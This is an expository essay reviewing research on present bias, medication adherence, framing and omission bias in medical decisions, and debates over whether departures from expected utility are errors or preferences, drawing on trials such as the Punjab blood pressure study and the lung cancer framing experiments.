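*Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health* (Bai, Handel and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in four villages where a private provider had started holding weekly blood pressure clinics. High blood pressure suits a test of present bias because it usually has no symptoms, so patients feel no worse when they put off seeing the doctor. The researchers screened 20,824 people and enrolled 1,725 adults over 30 who had high blood pressure or a high risk of it. Patients were advised to see the doctor every two months, or three times in the six-month trial. A visit cost 30 rupees, about an hour's pay at the minimum farm wage, and two thirds of the patients lived within a kilometre of the clinic.

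Households were randomly assigned to one of three groups. One group had no contract and paid at each visit. Another could buy a fixed contract, in which the patient paid 135 rupees in advance: 90 for three visits and a stake of 45, of which the clinic would return 15 at each visit. In the last group, the patient paid the 90 rupees and chose the size of the stake, from zero upwards. Within each group, half of the households got the visits at half price. Everyone received information about high blood pressure, and health workers visited every household to remind people about the clinics.

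| Offer | Bought a contract | Made at least one visit |
|---|---|---|
| No contract, full price | – | 8.9% |
| Fixed contract, full price | 13.6% | 9.5% |
| Personalised contract, full price | 14.1% | 9.9% |
| No contract, half price | – | 14.5% |
| Contract, half price | 25.7% fixed, 38.7% personalised | 13.7% |

The contracts had no detectable effect on attendance. Depending on the contract, between 62% and 77% of buyers never went to the clinic. Over 80% of those who could choose their stake chose a stake of zero. The half-price offer raised attendance, but adding a contract to it did not raise it further. Six months later, blood pressure and weight were no better in any treatment group than among patients who had received no offer.

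Someone who bought the full-price fixed contract and never made a visit lost 135 rupees, more than half a day's minimum wage. Bai and colleagues calculated that each visit made had to be worth 115 rupees for the group as a whole to break even. People in the area typically spent 150 rupees on a visit when they were ill, so a preventive visit might be worth enough to break even. But nearly as many patients made visits without any contract, so the contracts caused few of the visits.

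Bai and colleagues fitted the β–δ model to these choices. The average β was 0.365 and the average β̂ was 0.795, so patients had far less self-control than they expected. A patient with these averages would expect the pill's benefit of 1.3 to count as 1.03, enough to take it. On the day, it would count as only 0.47. In their simulations, a stake of 45 rupees per visit would have left patients better off on average, because most buyers would have attended. The stake of 15 left them worse off than no contract.

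An average β of 0.365 is very low. Laboratory experiments on effort have found 0.83 to 0.90, and a field study of gym attendance in the United States found 0.66, but one of mosquito nets in India found 0.31. Bai and colleagues say their estimate is arguably too low. The model attributes unused contracts to present bias, but some people may have bought one to please the interviewer or because of a passing worry. When asked afterwards, 12% of buyers mentioned persuasion or social pressure. The model also predicted that 18% of the patients who could buy the fixed contract at half price would attend, but only about 12.5% did.

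### Other reasons for missing medicines

On average, about half of patients with chronic illnesses keep to their long-term treatment. For blood pressure drugs, Mann and colleagues cite one review in which 31% of patients did not take them as prescribed and another in which 45% did not. Knowing whether patients meant to take the medicine helps separate present bias from other explanations. Patients who have bad side effects or doubt that the drug works should be less likely to plan to take it, whereas forgetting and present bias both stop patients from following a plan they have already made.

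Suh (2021), in *Verification of a theory of planned behavior model of medication adherence*, surveyed 357 Korean adults about their intentions and behaviour. People with higher present-bias scores took their medicines less reliably (a correlation of −0.19), but they intended to take them about as strongly as other people did (0.02). The β–δ model predicts this pattern, since β affects what patients do on the day and not what they plan. The scores are a rough measure of β, though. For example, Suh asked people whether they agreed that a prescribed drug generally takes a long time to work, which is closer to a belief about medicines than to β.

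Present bias accounted for under 4% of the variation in adherence in that survey. Patients' attitude to taking medicines as prescribed and their sense of control over whether they took them each accounted for about 12%. The questions about control included one on self-control, so the figure for control may include some of the effect of present bias.

Forgetting is the easiest explanation to test, because a reminder should help someone who forgot but not someone who remembered and put off treatment. Two weeks before the end of the Punjab trial, Bai and colleagues sent interviewers to remind a random half of the patients in person. Attendance didn't change, so forgetting probably doesn't explain the missed visits. This is much weaker evidence about missed pills, because a patient on a daily pill has about 180 chances to forget in six months, while a patient who forgets the clinic one week can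 go the next.

Doubt and distrust seem to matter more. In Punjab, 439 patients trusted the provider and believed that regular monitoring could keep them healthy. Among them, 19.5% of those offered the half-price personalised contract visited at least once, compared with 6.5% of those offered nothing, a larger difference than in the full sample. Bai and colleagues hadn't planned to study this subgroup, so the result is only suggestive, but it makes sense that contracts would work best for people who want to visit. Patients who bought contracts and then didn't visit did not report losing trust in the provider, so distrust explains the low demand for contracts better than it explains why buyers stayed away.

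Adherence also rises when patients have more to gain. About 50% of people given drugs to prevent a first heart attack or other cardiovascular disease take them properly, compared with 66% of those who have already had a heart attack. Patients who have had one probably also find the danger easier to imagine. *It will be worth it, in the end*, a theoretical paper on choices over time, argues that people make short-sighted choices because they fail to picture the future in enough detail. The β–δ model instead assumes that they can picture it without effort but give it less weight. If the paper is right, a patient who skips a pill might take it after thinking longer about what a stroke would be like.

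Cost is harder to separate from present bias, because the patient pays now. In *Myopia and Complex Dynamic Incentives*, Dalton, Gowrisankaran and Town (2015) studied older Americans whose insurance in 2008 stopped paying for drugs once their total drug spending reached $2,510, and started again only after they had spent a large sum of their own. They focused on patients who were close to the limit by the end of July, nearly all of whom went on to pass it. An extra prescription in spring uses up cover that would otherwise pay for a later one, so it costs these patients the full price in the end. A rational patient who knew this would buy about the same amount before and after the limit, but prescriptions fell by 21% as soon as patients passed it, with no decline beforehand.

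Dalton and colleagues estimated a β of zero, which would mean that patients ignored the future price completely. Price clearly caused the drop, and present bias is a good explanation for its timing. But patients who were short of cash or didn't know about the limit would have done the same without present bias.

Side effects overlap with present bias in the same way. In the model they are part of the bother, and β makes them weigh more against a benefit years away. A patient with a β of 0.7 whose side effects bring the bother of the pill to 1.2 would plan to take it and then skip it. Either a gentler drug or more self-control would lead the patient to take the pill, so neither side effects nor present bias is the single cause. The shares of non-adherence due to each cause therefore need not add up to 100%.

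### How much present bias explains

The Punjab trial gives a rough upper limit on how many missed clinic visits present bias can explain. Bai and colleagues estimated what a visit was worth to each patient in the long run, after subtracting the time and trouble but before the fee. For three quarters of patients it was worth less than 18 rupees, and the fee was 30. So fewer than 25% would have gone at full price even with perfect self-control, and about 9% did go. Of the 91 patients in every 100 who stayed away, present bias can explain at most 16, or less than a fifth. The rest didn't think the visit was worth the money, either because they doubted the benefit or discounted it steadily. The trial can't separate those two reasons, since estimates of the long-run discount factor, δ, ranged from 0.23 to 0.78 depending on the version of the model.

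Present bias could explain a larger share of missed pills, because patients who accept a prescription presumably have some intention of taking it. Suppose that every patient with a prescription intends to take the pill, that the benefit is 1.3, and that the bother varies evenly between patients from 0 to 1.3. With a β of 0.75, the average for rewards other than money, 75% of patients would take the pill and 25% would lapse. Studies typically find that about 50% of patients take their medicines properly. On these assumptions, present bias of average strength would account for at most half of the missed treatment. Present bias could account for all of the missed treatment only if β were about 0.5, which is well below the average estimate but above the one from Punjab.

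## How patients weigh the risks of procedures

Skipping a blood pressure pill slightly raises a patient's risk of a future stroke. The dangers of an operation, by contrast, come within a few hours or days, before any of the benefit, and a surgeon causes them at the patient's request. Refusing the operation may also be dangerous, because the disease continues. The patient therefore has to weigh the risk of immediate harm or death from the operation against the risk of slower harm or death from the disease.

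### Turning down better five-year survival

Some lung cancer patients can choose between surgery and radiotherapy. Surgery may give them a better chance of being alive in five years, but a few die during or soon after the operation. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients whose cancer was operable and found them very averse to any risk of immediate death. When the researchers combined these attitudes with survival data, they found that radiotherapy was the better treatment for several patients.

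Figures that McNeil used in a later experiment show how this can happen:

| Out of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Die during treatment | 10 | 0 |
| Die later in the first year | 22 | 23 |
| Die between one and five years | 34 | 55 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

For a patient who values living beyond five years at 1, dying during treatment at 0 and dying later in the first year at 0.1, the choice between surgery and radiotherapy depends on the value of living for between one and five years. Surgery is better if that value is 0.4 (0.498 against 0.463 for radiotherapy), but radiotherapy is better if it is 0.7 (0.628 against 0.600 for surgery). The two are equal when it is about 0.57.

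A patient who wants to live as many years as possible would probably be below 0.57, since someone who survives five years may live much longer. A patient who mainly wants to see a daughter finish school in two years might well be above it, and would then be rational to refuse the operation. A doctor who looked only at five-year survival would think this patient was making a mistake.

The 1978 argument assumes that the patients' aversion reflected their values. People often overweight small risks, and if some of these patients overweighted a 10% risk of death, radiotherapy looked better than their own values justified. Patients also differ in their preferences. In *Balancing benefits and risks in lung cancer therapies*, an experiment in which people with lung cancer chose between hypothetical treatments, over half always picked the one with the best chance of surviving five years.

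### Survival figures and mortality figures

Preferences between the two treatments also shift with the wording. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer. Some read that of every 100 surgery patients, 10 die during treatment, 32 have died by one year and 66 by five years. Others read the same results as survival figures, with 90 surviving treatment, 68 alive at one year and 34 at five. Overall, 75% chose surgery after reading the survival figures and 58% after reading the mortality figures. The physicians shifted in the same direction as the patients.

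McNeil and colleagues thought that the difference between 0 and 10 deaths seems larger than the difference between 100 and 90 survivors, so mortality figures make the operation's danger stand out. People also chose surgery more often when they read about life expectancy instead of the chances of dying by each date, perhaps because an average doesn't show the early deaths.

In the best-known framing experiment, people choose between saving some lives for certain and gambling on saving everyone, and they gamble more often when they read about deaths. Surprisingly, reading about deaths has the opposite effect in the lung cancer problem, where it makes people less likely to choose the riskier treatment.

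The facts are the same in both versions, so a rational patient should give the same answer to each. But Macchi and Zulato (2021) argue in *Numbers do not add up!* that many readers interpret the two versions differently. The mortality figures are running totals, whereas in ordinary conversation people expect each new number to add something. Readers who add the figures up get 108 deaths per 100 patients for surgery (10 + 32 + 66) and 101 for radiotherapy (0 + 23 + 78). One participant did this sum, noticed that the answer was impossible, and chose radiotherapy anyway.

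Macchi and Zulato first gave the original wording to 150 students in Milan. Of those who read the survival figures, 81% chose surgery, compared with 20% of those who read the mortality figures. This gap was much larger than in 1982, and it also appeared among students of medicine and statistics. Macchi and Zulato then rewrote the mortality figures so that each number covered only the additional deaths ("22 more", "34 more"). With this wording, 73% chose surgery after reading the survival figures and 71% after reading the mortality figures.

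In a third experiment, 430 people all read about deaths. Only 17% chose surgery when they saw running totals, compared with 69% when they saw additional deaths. About half of those who saw running totals said the numbers were wrong. Of those who chose radiotherapy after seeing running totals, 45% said they did so for its long-term results, which are worse than surgery's.

Much of the framing effect in this problem therefore seems to come from a mistaken belief about the numbers, which clearer wording can correct. Clearer wording may not remove all of it. The second experiment had only about 45 people reading each version, too few to rule out a remaining gap as large as the 17 points in the 1982 study. *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2013) used a version of the problem without running totals and still found that students leaned about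 half a point further towards surgery, on a six-point scale, when they read about survivors.

There is less evidence that wording changes what patients do. *A systematic review of the effects of positive versus negative framing* (Tang and Chooi, 2021) covered 12 studies of choices about cancer treatment. People without cancer consistently showed a framing effect, but there was not enough evidence of a robust effect in people with cancer. Asking people to justify their choice removed the effect. Showing them both survival and mortality figures did not, and in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* people who saw both were more inclined to choose surgery than people who saw only mortality. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, reviewed 35 studies of health messages with 16,342 participants and concluded that positive or negative wording may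 have little if any effect on behaviour. A patient who has several appointments before an operation has more chances than a student answering one question to work out that 90% survival means 10 deaths in 100.

### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

People may care about what causes a death as well as how likely it is. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting to be worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. Most of the research on it concerns vaccination, which is a very small procedure but, like an operation, is done to the patient and can itself cause harm.

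Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 20 people to imagine a flu that kills 10 in every 10,000 young children, and a vaccine that prevents the flu completely but sometimes kills. Each person gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. The average answer was about 5.5. Answers were similar when people were asked about supporting a law requiring the vaccine.

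When the vaccine had no side effects but sometimes failed, so that some vaccinated children died of flu, people accepted an average of 7.1 deaths. They accepted only about 4.4 when they read that 100 in every 10,000 children were susceptible to fatal side effects and that no test could identify them, although the overall risk was the same as before. Ritov and Baron think people hesitate to act when they know they are missing information, even if they can't get it. If so, a surgeon who tells patients that some people react badly to an anaesthetic, and that nobody can predict who will, may put them off more than the risk warrants.

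Ritov and Baron also describe an earlier experiment on treating an existing disease. The disease killed 20% of patients, and the treatment cured it but killed 15%. In 13% of cases people chose no treatment because they didn't want to be responsible for causing deaths. This happened whether they imagined themselves as the doctor, the patient or a health official.

Ritov and Baron say that most of their subjects showed no bias and a substantial minority did, despite the average of 5.5. Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, doubt that even the minority was biased. They argue that the method made subjects falsely appear to oppose vaccines, partly because naming an acceptable death rate requires a difficult trade-off. The scale also stopped at 10, so a careless answer could only make a person look biased against vaccinating. When Connolly and Reb asked 103 students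 and 192 other adults about a disease and a vaccine with balanced risks, a clear majority of each group chose to vaccinate, which people with a general preference for inaction would not have done.

The problem with the scale can't explain why people accepted more deaths from a vaccine that failed than from one with side effects, since they used the same scale for both. Later research suggests that whether harm comes from action or inaction affects how people judge a choice more than what they choose. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a meta-analysis of 21 samples, puts the average difference between acts and omissions at 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effects were larger on blame and morality than on decisions, and there were some signs of publication bias. *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue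 of replications, lists one successful 313-person replication of an early experiment. The replication's results also concerned immorality and responsibility.

People don't seem to think that a harm is worse when a vaccine causes it than when a disease does. Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani (2020), in *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, asked 202 women to imagine that their one-year-old was ill, either from a vaccine or from the disease it prevents. The women rated the severity of 24 symptoms, and the cause made no difference to their ratings or to what they remembered afterwards. But a parent may feel more to blame for a symptom that came from a vaccine.

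Even so, some people act on omission bias. *Nudging Immunity* describes a study in which people who showed the bias in hypothetical choices were less likely to get a free flu vaccination. According to *When taking action means accepting responsibility*, parents with a stronger bias gave vaccination a lower priority and expected to feel more to blame if it had side effects.

### Anticipated regret

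Expecting to blame themselves can also make people want to act. Connolly and Reb found that people's intentions depended on how much regret they expected to feel if vaccinating, or not vaccinating, turned out badly. Expected regret led some people to favour the vaccine and others to oppose it, and few mentioned action or inaction itself when they explained their choices. In the interviews in *Making sense of perceptions of risk of diseases and vaccinations*, most parents, whether or not their own children were immunised, thought they would feel worse if a child died of a disease they could have prevented, though a few said the opposite.

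Anticipated regret is therefore a better explanation than a general dislike of acting, but we can't use it to predict a choice until we know which outcome the person would regret more. Which one they would regret more may depend partly on what is normal. In *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, Baron and Ritov discuss evidence that some apparent omission bias is really a preference for the usual course. They also acknowledge findings that people sometimes have the opposite bias, towards action.

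Fagerlin, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005), in *Cure Me Even If It Kills Me*, asked people to imagine that they had cancer and could either treat it or leave it alone. When treatment raised the chance of dying, 65% of those offered surgery still accepted it, as did 38% of those offered a drug with the same effect. When treatment lowered the chance of dying, 10% refused surgery and 27% refused the drug. Omission bias predicts instead that people would be most reluctant to accept the harmful operation, since it is the most active way of causing harm.

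People who have lived with cancer may feel less pull toward treatment. In *How does the frame of communication affect cancer patients' decisions?*, Yoshida, Hirai and colleagues asked 1,360 cancer patients in Japan to imagine that their treatment had stopped working and that the only one left had no evidence behind it and probable side effects. Only 19% wanted it. The patients' answers did not differ significantly across five ways of advising them to stop, such as saying that most patients do. This result is hard to compare with that of Fagerlin and colleagues, who asked people about a new diagnosis. The Japanese patients were imagining the end of a long treatment, with a doctor advising them not to continue. For a new cancer, removing it is the usual course, and someone who did nothing and then died might seem to have given up.

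### Avoiding complications

Patients can also choose a deadlier operation to avoid complications. In *Can avoidance of complications lead to biased healthcare decisions?*, Amsterlaw, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2006) asked people to choose between two operations for colon cancer. One had a 20% death rate and no complications. The other had a 16% death rate and a 1% risk of each of four complications: a colostomy, chronic diarrhoea, a wound infection and occasional bowel blockage.

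One group was asked to choose between two operations. Out of every 100 patients, 80 recover fully and 16 die whichever operation they have. The other four die after the first operation but live with a complication after the second. Anyone who would rather have one of these complications than die should therefore choose the second operation. Yet 51% of the group chose the first, often explaining that the death rates were essentially the same.

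The preference for the deadlier operation was hard to change. Between 39% and 51% of people still chose it when researchers gave the risks as frequencies or combined the complications into one category, and 49% chose it even after being asked whether they would prefer each complication to death. People's tendency to overweight small risks doesn't fully explain this. The 1992 version of prospect theory includes that tendency, yet it predicts that people never prefer an option that differs from another only in that some survivors die instead. More likely, people treated the 16% and 20% death rates as equal and decided based on the complications, the only difference they still noticed.

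Peng and colleagues asked students to choose between two eye surgeons. After 200 operations by the first surgeon, 9 patients had slightly worse eyesight and 3 had an inflamed cornea. After 200 by the second, the figures were 2 and 10. Students preferred the first surgeon when they read how many patients had an inflamed cornea and how many had kept their eyesight. They preferred the second when they read how many had worse eyesight and how many had avoided inflammation. A difference of 7 is easier to see between 3 and 10 than between 197 and 190.

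It can be rational to accept a lower chance of survival to avoid a complication. In cancer of the larynx, surgery takes away normal speech, while radiotherapy usually preserves it but leaves fewer patients alive. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) interviewed 37 healthy firefighters and executives and estimated that about 20% would choose radiotherapy, accepting a higher chance of death for a much better chance of speaking normally. People who chose the deadlier colon operation, however, had said they preferred complications to death. If they meant it, they gained nothing they valued more than the lives lost.

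### Remembered pain

Patients who have already had a procedure decide about the next one partly from memory. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, asked 154 people to rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, and to judge the whole procedure afterwards. The examinations took between 4 and 67 minutes, but patients did not remember the longer ones as worse. Their overall judgments depended mostly on the pain at the worst moment and in the last few minutes, a pattern psychologists call the peak-end rule.

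One patient might rate the pain of a procedure at 4, 6, 8 and 7 in successive minutes, and another at 4, 6, 8, 7, 4 and 2. The second patient has all the pain of the first, plus two more minutes of pain. But the average of the worst and last ratings is 7.5 for the first patient and 5 for the second, so the second will probably remember a milder procedure.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, ran a trial with 682 patients. For a random half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for a short time at the end, which was uncomfortable but hurt less than what came before. These patients rated the whole experience at 4.4 out of 10 for unpleasantness, compared with 4.9 for the others. Over about five years, 43% of all the patients came back for another colonoscopy, and the odds of returning were about 1.4 times as high for those who had the milder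 ending.

Both effects are small, and the effect on return visits was barely statistically significant. But they show that patients can misjudge a procedure even after going through it. Someone whose last colonoscopy ended painfully will tend to expect too much pain from the next one, and a leaflet with the average pain rating might not outweigh that vivid memory.

### How doctors present elective procedures

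Apart from the colonoscopy studies, most of this evidence comes from imagined choices. Niu and Liu (2026), in *Optimizing physician-patient communication through an integrated perspective of prospect theory*, studied 320 patients scheduled for elective surgery or another invasive procedure at a hospital in Henan, China. Doctors on one campus explained procedures as usual. Doctors on the other also presented the benefits, the risks and the consequences of no treatment together, and gave rare risks as frequencies. They then asked about the patient's questions and needs, and adjusted the explanation or the plan.

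On the campus with the new method, 92.5% of patients accepted the procedure, compared with 78.8% on the other. An assessor rated their understanding of the risks higher, at 7.9 out of 10 against 5.9. Showing patients the danger of no treatment beside the danger of the procedure might reduce omission bias, because they can then see what they risk by refusing. Niu and Liu avoided using gain or loss wording to persuade patients because they think neither has a consistent advantage across medical settings.

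The study can't show that the new method caused the difference, because each campus used only one method and had its own doctors and patients. For example, 17 patients on the usual-care campus were paying for themselves, compared with 3 on the other. The usual-care campus also had 22 more refusals, and up to 14 of them could have come from the extra self-paying patients. The 30-day complication rate was 27% with the usual explanation and 11% with the new one. Better conversations are unlikely to prevent more than half of all complications, so the campuses probably differed in other ways too.

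A hospital couldn't correct for these tendencies by always encouraging patients to accept procedures, or by always warning them more strongly. Encouragement might help a parent who dreads being responsible for a side effect, but it could harm someone with a new cancer who would accept an operation that raises the risk of death. Even for lung cancer alone, the students in Milan mostly chose surgery or mostly refused it depending on whether they read "32 will have died" or "22 more".

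## Are these departures mistakes or preferences?

Suppose a healthy adult refuses a vaccine because it causes a severe reaction in one person in a million. The vaccine completely prevents a disease that will make 100 in every million unvaccinated people just as ill, so refusing is 100 times as dangerous as accepting. If the refusal is a mistake, a doctor has good reason to try to correct it, and a government can count the vaccine's benefits as if the patient wanted them. If it reflects what the patient cares about, correcting it would mean replacing the patient's values with the doctor's.

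Distorted decision weights can't explain this refusal, because they inflate the risk of the disease too. With the 1992 formula and a γ of 0.69, the reaction counts as about 72 in a million and the disease as about 1,730 in a million, so refusing still looks about 24 times as bad as accepting. The formula isn't reliable for risks this small, but any weighting that gives larger risks more weight than smaller ones favours the vaccine. So the patient must hold a false belief, ignore the probabilities, or object to something about the vaccine besides the illness it could cause.

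### Expected utility as the standard

The strictest view is that expected utility is the right standard and departures from it are errors. The economist Peter Wakker (2025) takes this view in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* and points out that Kahneman and Tversky did too. When they published prospect theory in 1979, they wrote that the departures it describes lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences".

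The main argument that these departures are mistakes concerns independence, the condition that mixing the same third option into two gambles, with the same probability, should not reverse a preference between them. Wakker argues that independence is rational because the possible outcomes of a gamble exclude each other. How much someone enjoys a wine can depend on the meal, because they have both at once. But a patient who has a bad reaction to a treatment doesn't also have the future in which nothing went wrong, so it is hard to see why the value of one should depend on the other.

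About one in a million people who accept the vaccine will become severely ill, compared with about 100 in a million who refuse. A person who treats every small medical risk the way this patient does will tend to end up worse off by their own values, even if any single refusal will probably do no harm.

On this view, correcting an error need not mean overriding anyone's values. Wakker describes how he, Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto used prospect theory in 2001 to remove the distortions from people's choices and recover their underlying tastes. For the vaccine patient, this would mean keeping the patient's own judgment of how bad the reaction is and multiplying it by one in a million. But the procedure assumes that everything it removes is an error. Some of the money managers who broke independence in the earlier experiment may have valued certainty for its own sake, and would have made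 the same choices after hearing the argument.

### Fear, regret and causing harm

If patients care about certainty or not being afraid, a calculation that includes only illness leaves out part of what matters to them. Djulbegovic and Elqayam distinguish "thin" theories of rationality, which take a person's goals as given, from "broad" theories, which also ask whether the goals make sense together and in context. They think some decisions have no right answer. Their example is yearly mammograms over ten years for women over 50, which prevent one death from breast cancer per 1,000 women but cause 50 to 200 false alarms and 2 to 10 unnecessary breast removals. Some women will accept those harms for a small chance of avoiding death, and others won't.

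Feelings can matter a great deal when the medical benefit is small. Suppose a patient loses 10 QALYs to severe illness, whether it comes from the disease or the vaccine. The vaccine spares 99 people in a million, an average gain of 0.00099 QALYs per person, or about nine hours of healthy life. A patient who worries for two weeks after the injection, at a quality of life 0.05 below normal, loses about 0.0019 QALYs. That is about twice the benefit, so refusing maximizes this patient's expected utility. If the worry lasted only a day, the loss would be 0.00014 QALYs and the patient should accept.

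Regret is much less likely to justify the refusal. The patient feels the fear for certain but would feel the regret only after a reaction, which has a one in a million chance. To justify refusing, the regret would have to be about 99 times as bad as the reaction, and worse still if the patient would also regret catching a preventable disease. Dislike of causing harm is harder to classify. If it is a feeling that comes with the decision, it counts in the same way as fear. If it is a moral rule against causing harm even to prevent more of it, this kind of calculation doesn't apply, though such a rule seems more natural for a parent deciding for a child than for an adult deciding about their own body.

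This position is weaker if the fear depends on a mistake. A patient who would stop worrying after a ten-minute conversation is better off having the conversation and then getting the vaccine than refusing it. If the conversation doesn't ease the fear, the fear is still a real drawback of getting the vaccine.

It is also too easy to describe a departure as a preference. For example, *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) adds a dislike of complexity to expected utility:

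V(p) = E[u] − λC(p)

Here E[u] is the expected utility of a gamble p, C(p) measures how complex the gamble is, and λ (lambda) is how much the person minds complexity. Someone with a positive λ will give up some expected utility for a simpler option, so a patient might turn down a vaccine because it has a long list of rare side effects. The formula describes that choice well, but an economist could write a similar term for almost any error, so a good fit doesn't show that the patient would defend the choice.

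### Rules that suit their setting

Supporters of ecological rationality, most prominently the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, judge a way of deciding by how well it works in the setting where people use it. They argue that a simple rule that ignores most of the information can be better than a full calculation, because the calculation needs numbers that people don't have or can only estimate badly. Djulbegovic and Elqayam give the example of deciding whether to admit patients with chest pain to a coronary care unit, where a short sequence of questions about readily available signs led to better decisions than a statistical model with 50 variables.

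Supporters also argue that many apparent biases come from how researchers word the question rather than from faulty reasoning. In the lung cancer problem, for example, most of the framing effect disappeared when Macchi and Zulato reworded the confusing mortality figures.

The vaccine patient may be following a rule such as "don't take medicine when you feel well". This is a good rule for most medicines, because a healthy person has little to gain from them, but it works badly for vaccines, which only help people who don't yet have the disease. The refusal would then come from misapplying the rule, and the patient might willingly accept the vaccine after hearing why vaccines are different.

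Critics call this position Panglossian, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*, because they think it assumes from the start that people are rational. This criticism is unfair to the version above, which leaves the success of each rule to be measured. But showing that a rule works well on average doesn't show that a particular choice was good.

### Improvable choices

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, offer a definition that avoids some of this dispute. A choice is improvable if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and no limits on reasoning would choose differently. Improvable choices include all mistakes, but also some choices that aren't mistakes. For example, a patient who follows a good rule of thumb because thinking harder isn't worth the effort has made no mistake, yet a health service could still improve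 on that choice by doing the thinking once for a million patients.

In their framework, the best choice is the option x, out of the available options X, with the highest value of:

u(F(y | x, I))

Here y stands for the consequences the person cares about, F for their probabilities given the option and the information (I), and u for the person's aims. The aims need not follow expected utility, so violating independence alone doesn't mean a choice could be improved. The decision can go wrong if the person misunderstands the options (X) or their consequences (F), fails to work out which option is best, or pursues the wrong aims.

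Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove the last of these. For example, evidence that people who drink a lot of sugary drinks give health too little weight usually shows that they don't know the risks or don't think about them, which is a misunderstanding of consequences. If someone understands all the consequences and still prefers the drinks, no further fact can show that the preference is wrong. The same goes for a patient who knows the figures for the vaccine and still dreads it.

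They also think that wrongly concluding a choice could be improved is worse than overlooking one that could, because governments use such findings to justify overruling people.

### Choices without risk

If people overweight a small risk because they dislike that risk, the pattern should disappear once the risk does. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested this by asking 673 people to put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes, such as 90 boxes with $25 each and 10 with nothing. In the lottery version, the experimenter would open one box at random and pay what was in it. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, the experimenter would pay the average of all 100 boxes, so this set would pay $22.50 for certain. Anyone who valued the mirror at another figure was making an error that could cost them money.

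In the lotteries, people behaved as prospect theory predicts. They overvalued small chances of winning and undervalued large ones, did the reverse for losses, and gave losses extra weight. They made the same errors with the mirrors, and people who made larger errors with mirrors also departed further from expected value in lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what economists call risk preference consists of mistakes people make when something is hard to value, and argued that such patterns therefore shouldn't influence policy.

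George Wu, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and Robert Walatka soon disputed the result with a reanalysis, which Wu (2025) reported in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*. Three quarters of the participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The typical participant in the remaining quarter valued the mirrors correctly and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

Simonsohn explained on the blog Data Colada how confusion could produce the pattern. People who answer carelessly tend to pick a figure near the middle of the scale, which is too high for a 10% chance of $25 and too low for a 90% chance. If four people in five valued the 10% mirror at the correct $2.50 and the fifth picked at random between $0 and $25, the average would be $4.50, and people would appear to overweight small probabilities. About 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing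 a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

Oprea (2025) pointed out in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the comprehension questions were meant to teach people the rules. Participants had to correct each error before going on, and the error rate for mirrors fell by more than half over the questions. Even among people who made no errors, the average valuation of every mirror differed from the correct one in the direction prospect theory predicts. About three quarters of the wrong valuations went in that direction.

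These last two points are weaker than they look, because careless answers could produce both results. A participant who picked a random figure between $0 and $25 would overvalue the 10% mirror about nine times in ten and the 25% mirror about three times in four. Oprea's better argument is that carelessness is part of what he is studying, because people put in less effort when a task is hard. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people are as careless elsewhere as they were in his experiment. In earlier laboratory studies they probably weren't. An ill patient with a long leaflet and eleven minutes with a doctor may be more like Oprea's confused participants than his careful ones.

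Wakker accepts the finding but rejects the inference. Kahneman and Tversky derived prospect theory from general features of perception, such as how people judge brightness and temperature by comparison with what they are used to. They expected similar patterns where there is no risk, so Wakker argues that finding some supports their theory. Economists usually use "preference" for whatever people choose. Wakker thinks readers missed this support for the theory because Oprea used the word only for what is truly good for the person, and explained this in a footnote. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea agreed that prospect theory has always been descriptive and that researchers have long been unsure what it describes.

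Oprea and Wakker therefore differ little in practice. Neither thinks a planner should respect an inflated weight on a small risk. Oprea would keep such weights out of policy, and Wakker would use prospect theory to measure and remove them.

### Three tests

Bernheim and colleagues compared three ways of telling whether a choice is improvable, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. In the main experiment, 999 people chose between a guaranteed sum and a chance of $30, such as $23 for certain or an 80% chance of $30. Sometimes the experimenters divided both probabilities by five, making the choice one between a 20% chance of $23 and a 16% chance of $30. Under the independence axiom, people should make the same choice both times.

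The certain sum was $1 above the gamble's average value half the time and $1 below it the other half, so someone who cared only about the average would choose the certain sum 50% of the time. People chose it 74% of the time. When both options were risky, they chose the safer one 15 percentage points less often, a shift called the common ratio effect. The tests were meant to show whether this caution and inconsistency could be improved.

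The simplest test is whether participants misunderstood the choices. Before each choice, two thirds of them filled in a table of the possible payments and their probabilities. They made an error in 11% of the tables for risky choices. Those who filled in the table correctly were more cautious than those who didn't (75% against 67%) and showed a larger common ratio effect (15 points against 8), so misunderstanding doesn't explain either pattern.

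To check how many mistakes this test misses, Bernheim and colleagues had people choose between two certain payments, at least one of which they had to work out from a formula such as 0.80 × $30. People chose the smaller payment 11% of the time, and in a quarter of those cases they had filled in the table correctly. The test probably misses more mistakes when choices involve risk, because people can get more things wrong than a table can cover.

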